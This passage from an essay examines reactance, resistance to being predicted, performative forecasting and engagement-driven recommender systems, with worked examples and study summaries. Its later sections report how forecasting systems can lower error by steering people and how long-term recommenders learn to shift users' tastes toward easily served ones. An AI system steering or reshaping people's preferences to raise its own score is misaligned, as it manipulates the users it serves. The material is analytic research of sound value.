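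Reactance is measured by anger and negative thoughts, but insults and bad arguments also cause these. In *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment on smart thermostats, people responded with more anger and negative thoughts to automatic changes that came without an explanation. But the temperature setting also affected both, so some of the measured reactance may be dislike of the temperature.

### Advice that backfires

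Fitzsimons and Lehmann ran four experiments, all with University of Pennsylvania students, to test whether people would defy expert advice that contradicted their first impressions.

In the first experiment, students compared four granola bars:

| Bar | Taste (out of 10) | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 125 |
| B | 8 | 365 |
| C | 9 | 220 |
| D | 6 | 150 |

Bar C is tastier than B and has fewer calories, and A is better than D on both counts, so the reasonable choice is between A and C. After looking at the bars, students read a recommendation for or against B or C, either from a health magazine or from a stranger who had taken part in a taste test at a mall.

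The later experiments used only expert advice, for or against the attractive option. In the second, some students learned that they might receive the bar they chose, while the rest learned that they might receive a random one. The third and fourth used a questionnaire to divide students into those more and less prone to reactance. The fourth also replaced the granola bars with three small cars and the health magazine with a car magazine.

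| Experiment | Group | Chose the attractive option after advice for it | Chose it after advice against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Granola bars (130 students) | Advice from the magazine | 71% | 93% |
| | Advice from the stranger | 60% | 59% |
| 2. Granola bars (90 students) | Might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| | Might receive a random bar | 75% | 44% |
| 3. Granola bars (119 students) | More prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
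| | Less prone to reactance | 63% | 36% |
| 4. Cars (99 students) | More prone to reactance | 47% | 92% |
| | Less prone to reactance | 53% | 52% |

In the first experiment, students were more likely to choose bar C if the magazine advised against it. They were also more likely to choose C when the magazine recommended B, the bar that was worse on both counts. But defiance mostly moved students from one good bar to the other, since 124 of the 130 chose A or C.

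The second experiment fits Brehm's theory well, because students defied the advice only when their choice could affect what they received. Those who might receive a random bar had no real freedom to defend. Students may instead have thought harder about a choice with consequences, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann accept that this could have contributed. In the third and fourth experiments, they measured how much students cared about the product and found that it made no significant difference.

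In the third experiment, the students prone to reactance went against the advice, while the others tended to follow it. The percentages imply that about 58% of all the students chose bar C whichever way the magazine advised. The advice had substantial effects in opposite directions, so the total alone would suggest that it had no effect.

The groups were small. In the first experiment, the 93% works out at 13 of 14 students and the 71% at 12 of 17. A more serious limitation is that every student received advice, so the experiments don't show how many would have chosen the attractive option without any. Some of the gap could come from students who resisted a recommendation in favor of that option, as Mr Smith resisted golf. The students had also formed an impression before they read the advice, and people who hear the advice first may respond differently.

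Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that a retailer may sometimes do better to give no recommendation than an unwelcome one, even when it knows the customer is about to choose badly.

### How much difference pressure makes

Later research supports the order of Brehm's steps. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) ran an online experiment with 955 people and found that the sequence of perceived threat, reactance and response fitted the data better than the alternatives. They also found that a request for advice can feel like pressure. When someone hinted at wanting advice about a problem they seemed able to control, the people approached felt a greater threat to their own freedom, and the resulting reactance made their advice worse.

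Pictures, as well as words, can make people feel pressured. Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, showed Swiss participants environmental posters with different pictures. Participants felt more pressure from a poster if the person in it looked angry or was photographed from below.

These reactions usually have a modest effect on what people do. The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covered 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, and the results mostly agreed with the theory. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but relatively weak, and that results varied widely between studies. Adding more forceful phrases to a message didn't reliably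 produce a stronger reaction.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses led by Li Zixi and Jingyuan Shi, found a correlation of 0.21 between forceful language and anger, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between anger and persuasion was −0.23. If forceful language affects persuasion only through anger, the correlation between the two is the product of these figures, about −0.05. That is roughly equivalent to a gentle message persuading 52% of people and a forceful one persuading 48%. The true effect could be smaller, because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to be angry about it.

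Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, which announced the research, claims that forceful language drives people to do the opposite of what a message asks. The correlations don't show this, because a forceful message can persuade fewer people than a gentle one and still do some good. Similarly, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) concluded in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* that messages stressing scientific agreement on climate change may cause reactance in conservatives, but that the combined evidence doesn't show that they backfire.

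Repeated interference with something people care about may have larger effects. In *Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions*, Gu, Yin and Rai (2026) studied 2.89 million Wikipedia contributors and more than 70,000 articles on US politics. Contributors tended to write with more political slant when automated programs moderated content in their area of interest. The association was stronger after repeated moderation and among people with stronger political biases, but weaker among those with more experience of sensitive topics.

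This evidence comes from real behaviour on a very large scale, but Gu and colleagues observed the moderation rather than assigning it at random, so contributors who were already becoming more partisan may have attracted more moderation. The data also end in April 2010, when moderation programs were much simpler than they are now.

People don't seem to resist AI very strongly in general. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that responses to AI were, on average, 0.21 standard deviations less favorable than responses to the alternative. At that difference, a random response to AI would be less favorable than a random response to the alternative about 56% of the time. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. It also partly reflects doubts about whether AI is any good, so reactance can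 explain only part of this small effect.

### What a learner would infer

Even a modest reaction can mislead a system that learns preferences, if it ignores the advice that came before a choice. Suppose that Daniel is choosing between hotel x, which is worth 5 to him, and hotel y, which is worth 4.5. When the website tells him to take one of them, that hotel loses 1 point of appeal. The noisily rational model, with β = 1, then gives these probabilities:

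| What the website tells him | Appeal of x | Appeal of y | Chance that he picks x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4.5 | 62% |
| "Take x" | 4 | 4.5 | 38% |
| "Take y" | 5 | 3.5 | 82% |

If the website always recommends x, Daniel usually picks y. A learner that records only the two hotels and his choice will infer that he likes y better by half a point, when he actually likes x better by that amount. More choices of the same kind would only strengthen this mistaken inference. If the learner then started recommending y, Daniel would usually pick x, and the learner would eventually infer that he likes x better, even though his opinion of the hotels had never changed.

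An engineer could correct this by adding a penalty for pressure to the model:

appeal = worth − a, if someone told him to take the option

The learner can't determine the penalty a from choices that Daniel always makes after the same advice, because a hotel worth 5 with a penalty of 1 looks exactly like a hotel worth 4 with no penalty. It also needs some choices that he makes without advice or after different advice. In the table, x trails y by 0.5 points when the website recommends x and leads by 1.5 when it recommends y. The true difference between the hotels is the midpoint, a lead of 0.5 for x. Each recommendation shifts the lead by 1 point from there, so the penalty is 1.

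This calculation assumes that Daniel resists both recommendations equally and learns nothing from either, but real advice often carries information. The less reactant students in Fitzsimons and Lehmann's third experiment tended to follow the magazine, so the right value of a for them would be negative. A single average penalty for everyone would be near zero, which would be wrong for both the more and the less reactant students.

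Advice can also lower an option's appeal for reasons other than reactance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists concern about deception and reluctance to change as separate motives. If Daniel suspects that the website earns a commission on hotel x, he may take the recommendation as a sign that x is worse than it looks. Proof that the website earned no commission would restore the hotel's appeal if suspicion were his only objection, but not if he minded the pressure itself.

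A learner can make the opposite mistake when people have no hope of resisting. Laurin and colleagues' results suggest that people may talk themselves into accepting a rule they can't change. If the learner's only data came from asking them afterwards, it could infer that they had wanted the rule all along.

### Value or distortion

Correcting for pressure recovers what Daniel thinks of the hotels, but we still have to decide how much weight to give his dislike of pressure. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, argue that reactance serves a need for autonomy, which would make it more than a reflex. Cross-cultural research also suggests that reactance depends on what people value. Steindl and colleagues report that people from individualist cultures showed more reactance when asked to lend someone their own business car, while people from collectivist cultures showed more when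 another branch asked to borrow their branch's cars.

Other findings make reactance look less like a considered objection, because researchers can reduce it without changing what people are free to do. Schumpe and Leander describe experiments in which participants who could first give their opinion of a different product then felt less reactance towards the target advertisement and liked its product more. Rosenberg and colleagues report that a reminder such as "you are free to refuse" can also reduce reactance and make people more likely to comply.

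These results show that a persuader can reduce someone's resistance without removing the reason for it, so a learner shouldn't assume that a person who stops resisting has stopped minding. The results don't prove that the underlying want is false. A need for autonomy might be like hunger, which is real even though a snack reduces it. People may also value a reminder of their freedom as a sign of respect.

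A better way to judge reactance is to ask whether the person endorses it on reflection. For Daniel, the test would go like this:

1. Stop the pressure and wait for any anger to pass.
2. Tell him what each hotel offers and how the pressure affected his choice.
3. Ask him which hotel he wants now and, as a separate question, whether he still objects to the pressure.

If he switches to x and no longer minds the pressure, reactance distorted his choice. If he keeps y because giving in would bother him more than staying in a slightly worse hotel, his choice expressed a value. He might also switch to x but still want the website to stop pushing him, in which case his booking was poor evidence of which hotel he prefers but good evidence of how he wants others to treat him. A helper should then keep offering x without pressuring him.

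Medical treatment is a likely case of distortion. Rosenberg and colleagues cite evidence that people with depression or bipolar disorder are less likely to keep taking their medication if they are prone to reactance. Someone who stopped taking an effective drug only because a doctor was overbearing would probably regret it later, but someone who stopped because of the side effects might not. The test therefore also has to establish why the person stopped.

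Many people would probably endorse, on reflection, the reactance they feel on behalf of others. Steindl and colleagues describe research in which people felt a threat to freedom, and the emotions that go with it, when they saw or read about someone restricting another person, even though they had no freedom of their own to recover. Someone who gets angry because a colleague has no say in a decision could easily object more strongly after thinking it over calmly.

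The drinking age may be a mixed case. According to a 1989 study by Engs and Hanson, underage American college students drank more after the legal age rose from 18 to 21. A student might later regret the drinking but still believe that 19-year-olds should be free to decide. A Florida campaign used reactance to discourage smoking, by presenting cigarette companies as manipulative. People who avoided smoking as a result would probably be glad, though some might object to campaigners provoking their anger to steer them.

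The test is not always reliable. People may endorse a restriction because they have rationalized it, and an interviewer who presses them to reconsider may provoke more reactance. The greatest risk is that a helper answers the question on the person's behalf. It could then dismiss every refusal as reactance that the person would later disown, and Daniel would have no effective way to refuse.

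## The wish not to be predicted

Pressure was only half of Daniel's complaint. He also disliked learning that the website had forecast his booking. He might be objecting to any of three things:

- Being forecast at all. If someone asked him in advance, he would object even to a forecast that nobody would ever read or act on.
- Being told. He could live with a secret forecast, but hearing that the website knew what he would do spoils the choice for him.
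- Having the forecast used on him. The website might raise the price of the room it expects him to take, or hide cheaper ones.

The website could keep its forecasts secret, which would address Daniel's complaint about being told them. But then he would find it harder to discover whether anyone was using them against him.

### Defying the forecast

The narrator of Fyodor Dostoevsky's 1864 novel *Notes from Underground* objects to being predicted at all. He imagines that scientists will one day draw up tables of everything people want. He thinks a person would then choose something stupid or harmful just to prove that he was a man and not a piano key, and would go mad on purpose if the tables covered that too.

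Few people would ruin themselves to spoil a table, but many might give up something small to do it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described such a person precisely and called them a "contrapredictive". Suppose hotel x is worth 5 points to Daniel and hotel y 4.5, as before, and that he also enjoys proving the website wrong. If that pleasure is worth more than 0.5 points to him, he will take whichever hotel the website didn't predict.

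Scriven argued that nobody can rationally predict such a person under certain conditions:

1. The predictor works out Daniel's choice from a body of information, which includes any laws of psychology it needs.
2. Daniel has the same information, and enough time to work out what it implies before he chooses.
3. If it implies that he will take x, he takes y. If it implies that he will take y, he takes x.
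4. So the information leads either to a false prediction or to no prediction.

Keeping the forecast from Daniel doesn't help, because he can work it out. Expecting defiance and reversing the forecast doesn't help either, because he can work out the reversal too. In Scriven's words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Scriven thought that someone could explain Daniel's choice afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted it, and he didn't conclude that human choices have no causes.

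Scriven used a demonstration to argue that Daniel would not have to do what a predictor said, even if it knew everything about him. Someone guesses aloud whether Daniel will turn his head left or right, and Daniel does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so after ten rounds there is only one chance in 1,024 that he has never defied the all-knowing answer.

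In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson found that the argument has a hidden premise, that the predictor and Daniel can both finish their calculations. If the predictor can't finish, its failure only shows that it was too slow, and Daniel has to finish to outguess it. But each calculation has to allow for the other. Suppose that outguessing someone takes one more step than they can perform. If Daniel can perform 100 steps, the predictor needs 101, and Daniel would need 102 to outguess that predictor. However many steps each can perform, they can't both finish.

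Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think real calculations would be different. Without that premise, the outcome depends on whether the predictor or the person being predicted can calculate more. Scriven's argument then shows that any given predictor could meet someone it can't predict, but not that anyone could escape every predictor.

That puts Daniel at a disadvantage, because a booking website has far more computing power than he does, and data about him that he has never seen. He could toss a coin, as Scriven suggests for people who can't work out the forecast. A random choice among n options leaves the predictor with a 1/n chance of being right. But Daniel would then book the worse hotel half the time, losing 0.25 points on average. A system that learns preferences would also wrongly infer that he likes the two hotels equally, because he would split his bookings evenly between them.

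### Forecasts that change what happens

Making a forecast can cause it to come true (a self-fulfilling forecast) or to fail (a self-defeating one). *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an example of each. If a video service predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it. When a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers take it and the road fills up.

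Suppose the website announces a probability q that Daniel will take hotel x, and he reacts by taking it with probability 1 − q. If it announces 90%, he takes x only 10% of the time, and if it announces 20%, he takes x 80% of the time. The announcement is accurate only when

q = 1 − q, so q = ½

An unannounced forecast has no such limit. If Daniel takes x 90% of the time when he hears no forecast, a private forecast of 90% is exactly right. If the website announces its forecasts, its predictions of his choice go from 90% accurate to no better than a coin flip.

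In 1954 Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast even though voters would react to it. He showed that at least one accurate forecast exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the vote. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why with a drawing of a square. The horizontal axis is the announced share of the vote, the vertical axis is the resulting share, and a line runs from the left edge to the right. If the line is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and there the forecast equals the result. Daniel's line touches the diagonal at one half.

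Scriven objected that real reactions can change abruptly. Some voters might desert a candidate the moment a poll shows that candidate winning. In the same way, Daniel might always take x if the website puts the chance at 50% or less, and never take it otherwise. No announcement can then be accurate, because any figure up to 50% is too low and any higher figure is too high.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can overcome such jumps by randomizing. If the website announces 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the rest of the time, Daniel takes x half the time, and the forecasts match the results on average. But Perdomo also shows that forecasts can be accurate in this sense while explaining none of the variation in what people do. Here, the website would always announce about 50%, even though Daniel's choice depended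 entirely on which of the two numbers it had just announced.

Perdomo and three colleagues brought this problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are supposed to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that such a model can reduce its errors either by learning what people already tend to do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

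Steering a customer can lower a website's prediction error even when an accurate forecast is available. Suppose a more suggestible customer's chance of taking hotel x is 30% plus half of whatever chance the website announces. The outcome is 1 if she takes x and 0 if she doesn't, and the error is the squared difference between the outcome and the announced chance.

| Announced chance | Her actual chance of taking x | Average squared error |
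|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only accurate announcement is 60%, but the website gets a lower error by announcing 100% and pushing her towards the hotel. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this problem is widespread. Under fairly mild assumptions, when a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, even if the scoring rule rewards honesty for forecasts that have no effect.

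A system could start steering people simply because its designers rewarded it for accurate forecasts. Daniel's worry about how the website uses its forecasts therefore doesn't depend on anyone wanting to exploit him.

Accurate forecasts can do harm too. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) models a group that avoids a likely disaster only if enough members pay to prevent it. If everyone trusts the forecasts, a prediction that nobody will pay comes true, because no one sees any point in paying alone. A prediction that just enough members will pay also comes true, but the paper shows that a forecaster that keeps retraining for accuracy will probably end up with the disastrous prediction.

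### How people react to being predicted

The evidence that people wish to be unpredictable comes mainly from studies of competition. In one experiment in *Being Unpredictable Friend or Foe Matters* (Ybarra, Keller and colleagues, 2010), people drew a moth's flight path in a supposedly separate study, and the competition group drew more variable and less predictable paths than the cooperation group. In another experiment, people who expected a competitive interaction described themselves as harder to predict, less willing to open up and more willing to mislead.

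The moth result is more interesting because drawing an erratic path gave no one an advantage over a rival. The difference could mean that competitors became harder to predict, that cooperators made themselves easier to predict, or both. In each case, it is evidence against a fixed dislike of being predicted.

The University of Michigan's press release, *Can companies really predict what we like online?* (2010), goes further and warns marketers about people's "natural aversion to being predicted". The two experiments involved about 200 students, and their moth drawings and self-descriptions provide little evidence about shoppers. *Outgroup primes induce unpredictability tendencies under conditions of distrust* (2013) adds a little support for the link to distrust. In its experiments, subliminal reminders of another racial group made distrustful people report stronger tendencies to be unpredictable,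 but other researchers have often failed to replicate the effects of subliminal cues.

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, tested whether people act differently after seeing a forecast of their own behaviour. They trained an AI on about 15,700 earlier decisions in which one person received money and chose how much to give to another. The AI then used basic facts about each new participant to predict whether they would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. People who saw their forecast tended to give less, but they weren't significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range.

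Highly reactant participants gave less than the predicted range. This differs somewhat from the defiance Scriven described, since a contrapredictive whom the AI expected to be stingy would have given more. Giving fell most when an earlier participant had decided to withhold the forecast, so secrecy may also cause resentment.

Gorny and colleagues also describe a 1975 study by Hannah and others that found clearer defiance. After taking a personality test and hearing that it could predict their choices, people chose between pairs of card designs. They went against the predictions more often when the researchers had described the test as moderately or highly accurate than when they had described it as inaccurate. But everyone received the same payment whichever designs they chose, so people lost no money by defying the predictions.

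### Giving up a sure dollar

Other people seem to act as predicted, even when doing so costs them money. *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants, based on Newcomb's problem. In this version, Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and is empty otherwise. The participant then takes either both boxes or only Box B, without knowing the prediction.

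| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more in either column. But if the AI is right with probability p, people who take only Box B receive an average of 3p dollars, while people who take both receive 1 + 3(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Taking only Box B therefore pays more on average when p is more than two thirds.

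In the first study, 41 of 100 participants gave up the sure dollar by taking only Box B when an AI was supposedly predicting their choice. When a random wheel filled the box instead, 26 of 100 did so, although they had no reason to. In the second study, with 601 participants, 42–45% gave up the dollar with the AI and 15% with a random generator. Across the two studies combined, the odds of giving up the dollar (the number of people who did divided by the number who didn't) were 3.39 times as high with the AI. The AI made no real predictions, and nobody told participants how accurate it was.

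Naito and Shirado call the effect "predictive binding". They think people assume the AI has foreseen what they will do, and then feel that their action should match the prediction. Expected winnings don't explain the choices well. On average, participants in the second study thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time, which is less than two thirds. Those who took only Box B also didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both did. Participants' beliefs about free will made no difference either. But people who liked taking risks were more likely to give up the dollar, so some may have been gambling on the $3.

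This looks like the opposite of defiance. Participants could get the top payoff of $4 only by taking both boxes after the AI had predicted they would take only Box B. A contrapredictive who expected that prediction would have had two reasons to take both boxes, to earn more money and to prove the AI wrong. Still, the task doesn't show that people like being predicted, because participants never heard the prediction and stood to gain $3 if the AI predicted they would take only Box B.

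The effect also appears when a human expert makes the prediction. In the third study, 303 people imagined situations such as looking for a job. In that story, a company makes offers only to candidates it predicts won't interview elsewhere. It has already made its decision, and the candidate must choose whether to turn down another interview. Across three such stories, people made the equivalent of the Box B choice 11% of the time when nobody predicted their choice, 27% when an AI did and 37% when a human expert did.

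In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the results. When the AI predicted "both" every time, its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, because more and more people took both boxes. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling pattern. It may also be ordinary learning, since anyone who took only Box B in this version got nothing.

The findings are easier to reconcile if people care who is predicting them and how the prediction will be used. A rival who predicts someone correctly can beat them, but in the box task a correct prediction could earn the participant $3.

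### Privacy, manipulation or a taste for surprise

Lewis and Richardson noted in passing that someone might avoid being predicted because they stand to lose by it, or because they simply dislike it. One could find out which is true of Daniel by asking what would satisfy him.

| What Daniel wants | What would satisfy him | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| To be unpredictable | Choosing by coin toss | A promise never to use the forecast |
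| Privacy | A website that deletes his data and makes no forecast | A coin toss, if the website keeps his records |
| Not to be manipulated | A reliable ban on using forecasts to press or overcharge him | A website that keeps quiet about its forecasts |

The wish not to be predicted seems to be the least common of these wants. People often try to be predictable, for example by making promises, and Daniel is probably pleased when his sister knows how he takes his coffee. None of the experiments shows people paying to avoid a forecast that could do them no harm. A researcher could look for such people by telling participants that she will write down a forecast of their next choice and burn it unread, then asking what they would pay her not to make the forecast. Anyone who trusted her and was still willing to pay would be objecting to the prediction itself.

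Privacy explains why Daniel might accept a forecast from his sister and resent the same one from a website, since people usually want a say in who knows what about them. It also applies to forecasts that nobody uses. But it explains little about reactions to forecasts based on public facts. For example, Daniel might not mind a hotel guessing that people attending a conference will want to stay near the venue, but he might object if the hotel doubled its prices because of that guess.

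A claim against manipulation fits the higher prices, and it fits Ybarra and colleagues' results best, because their participants became evasive when a predictor might be an opponent. But the claim has to cover more than exploitation. Ruth's top-up AI took nothing from her and never lied, but it used its forecast to cancel the effect of her work. A website meant to help Daniel could do something similar by removing every hotel except the one it correctly predicted he would choose, on the grounds that perfect prediction makes the others unnecessary as insurance.

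Even a broad ban on manipulation would not cover what happened to Naito and Shirado's participants. The AI didn't urge them to do anything or tell them what it expected, but many still gave up a dollar because they thought it had predicted their choice. A website could try to avoid this effect by keeping its forecasts secret, but then its customers couldn't object to them. If it discloses the forecasts, some customers will change their choices, as people also do when they know their behaviour trains a system.

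## Recommender systems that learn from behaviour

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts, songs or products to show each person on a platform. It learns from behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does, but it also decides what people see, and therefore what behaviour it can learn from next. When Maya opens a video app, it works in a loop:

1. **Predict.** For each available video, a model estimates how likely she is to finish it, like it or comment on it.
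2. **Rank.** The app combines these estimates into one score and shows her the videos that score highest.
3. **Observe.** It records what she watches, likes and skips.
4. **Retrain.** The new records become training data, and the model's next predictions shift to fit them.

Platforms call these responses engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

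Critics make three separate complaints about this loop:

- It learns people's impulses instead of their considered wants.
- It changes the wants it measures.
- It narrows what people come across, even when it guesses right.

Suppose the app could perfectly predict what Maya would want on reflection, including how she would like her tastes to develop. It would not need to feed her impulses or push her tastes in a direction she would reject. But it could still show her only the ten videos she would have picked from a thousand, so the complaint about narrowing would remain. Perfectly predicting her behaviour, rather than what she would want on reflection, could make the other two problems worse.

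### Impulses and considered wants

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host whose guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host means well, but mistakes the guest's behaviour for a preference and refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their model divides a person into an impulsive side and a considered side. If a video triggers the impulse to carry on, the person watches the next one automatically. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, allowing for how long the impulsive side is likely to keep going. Four numbers determine what happens:

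- v is the average value of a video while the considered side is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the considered side is still interested.
- p is the chance that a video triggers the impulse to carry on, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

If the person opens the app, the averages are:

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

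net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos Maya watches while she is interested. The second covers those she watches on impulse afterwards, each of which costs her W. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that her interest lasts for ten videos on average:

| What the app offers | Videos watched | Net benefit to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| No moreishness (p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
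| Some moreishness (p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| More (p = 0.75) | 13 | 2 |
| Still more (p = 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
| Too much (p = 0.9) | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| No moreishness, but longer-lasting interest (q = 0.933) | 15 | 7.5 |

A platform that measures only watch time can't distinguish the 15-video session that gives Maya no benefit from the one that gives her a benefit of 7.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how much the content makes people want more) varies, the level that maximizes watch time leaves the user with no benefit. Any further increase makes the user quit, which would puzzle the platform's operators because engagement had been rising until then.

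Videos that make people want to keep watching aren't always bad for them. If the funniest videos are both the most valuable and the hardest to stop watching, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. The model also treats the side of a person that deliberates as the real person, which is a moral judgment. Someone who planned to read all evening but watched comedy instead might decide the next day that the plan was too strict.

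Milli and colleagues looked for a gap between what Twitter users engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets that the ranking algorithm put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, which suggests that the algorithm didn't serve only their impulses. But they liked its political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed considerably more anger. Twitter had already found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

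The audit therefore supports the complaint about impulses only for political content, not for the feed as a whole. Even for politics, some people may have enjoyed the angry tweets but not wanted to admit it. The results also come from two weeks on one platform, nearly four years ago.

### Changing what people want

A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement can raise its score by changing people's tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he saw them. Leaving him alone is worth 0. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he values each one at 100.

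| Conspiracy videos shown | Total, by Bob's tastes at the time | Total, by his original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, converting him is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two videos ahead. This holds even if the system predicts his reactions correctly throughout, since he does like the later videos.

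We can't conclude from the numbers alone that converting Bob is wrong. If the videos were operas, which he disliked at first and then came to love, the same table could describe a good musical education. To distinguish the two cases, we need a view, separate from Bob's ratings, about which changes are legitimate.

Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob, but it would then always choose clickbait, which gets clicks now and loses trust later. Judging everything by Bob's initial tastes would also protect him, but if he already believed in conspiracies when the system started, the system would work to keep him believing in them.

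Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either encourages questionable influence or forbids too much. One of the most cautious objectives allows a policy only if every version of the person who might result would think it at least as good as doing nothing, and for Bob the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a recommender would learn by trial and error to shift users' tastes. Their simulated users drifted towards tastes that the feed seemed likely to satisfy, and some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the feed had been random.

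| Recommender | By tastes at the time (engagement) | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that were easy to serve, and they ended up choosing items that would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can learn to shift users' tastes without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens on real platforms, because the researchers designed the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase engagement.

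Field experiments haven't settled the matter. Milli and colleagues describe 2023 research by Andrew Guess and others, which found that the Facebook and Instagram ranking algorithms had no significant effect over up to three months on how people felt about their political opponents. But changing some users' feeds doesn't show how ranking affects what everyone else posts. Hostility towards a party is also different from a taste for a certain kind of video, so Maya's viewing habits could change while her politics stayed the same.

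In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose limiting how much. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, then cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps. Suppose long videos would make up 40% of Maya's viewing under the baseline, but the app reduces this to 38%, 36% and 34% in three successive weeks. The gaps are 2, 4 and 6 points, which add up to 12, so a cap of 10 on the sum would rule out the app's policy.

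An engineer could measure influence this way, but the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline for some systems and a human tutor for educational ones. A cap on the size of a change also restricts a shift towards opera as much as an equal shift towards conspiracy theories.

Another of their constraints requires that people endorse the result. Bob would probably endorse it after his conversion, since he now likes the videos. Protecting him would therefore take a further constraint, which forbids a system from making people's factual mistakes worse. The framework is still untested, and it does not specify the size of each limit.

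### Narrowing what people come across

A feed can become narrow even when the app makes no mistake about what someone likes. Suppose Maya is in the mood for cooking videos 60% of the time, history 30% and astronomy 10%, and the app knows these chances exactly but can't tell which mood she is in. If it recommends the three subjects in those proportions, it matches her mood 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If it always recommends cooking, it is right 60% of the time. An app that maximizes correct guesses will never show her history or astronomy.

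If the app knew her mood, it would show her astronomy videos again, but that would not give her back the choice of what to watch. The app could show her one video at a time, always the one she would have picked, and she could object to that just as she objected to the shortened list of hotels.

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 studies and explains why narrowing is hard to measure. Simulations rest on strong assumptions, and observing users rarely shows what caused their behaviour. Experiments can show causes, but outside researchers have little access to platforms. Recommendations may also affect a control group indirectly, through the choices of people who received them.

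Kanwal and Tran cite research in which recommenders made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied overall. Such a study can show that people consume a narrower range of things, but not whether they mind. The hospital survey addresses that question more directly, because it asked whether a longer list was better even when the best option stayed the same.

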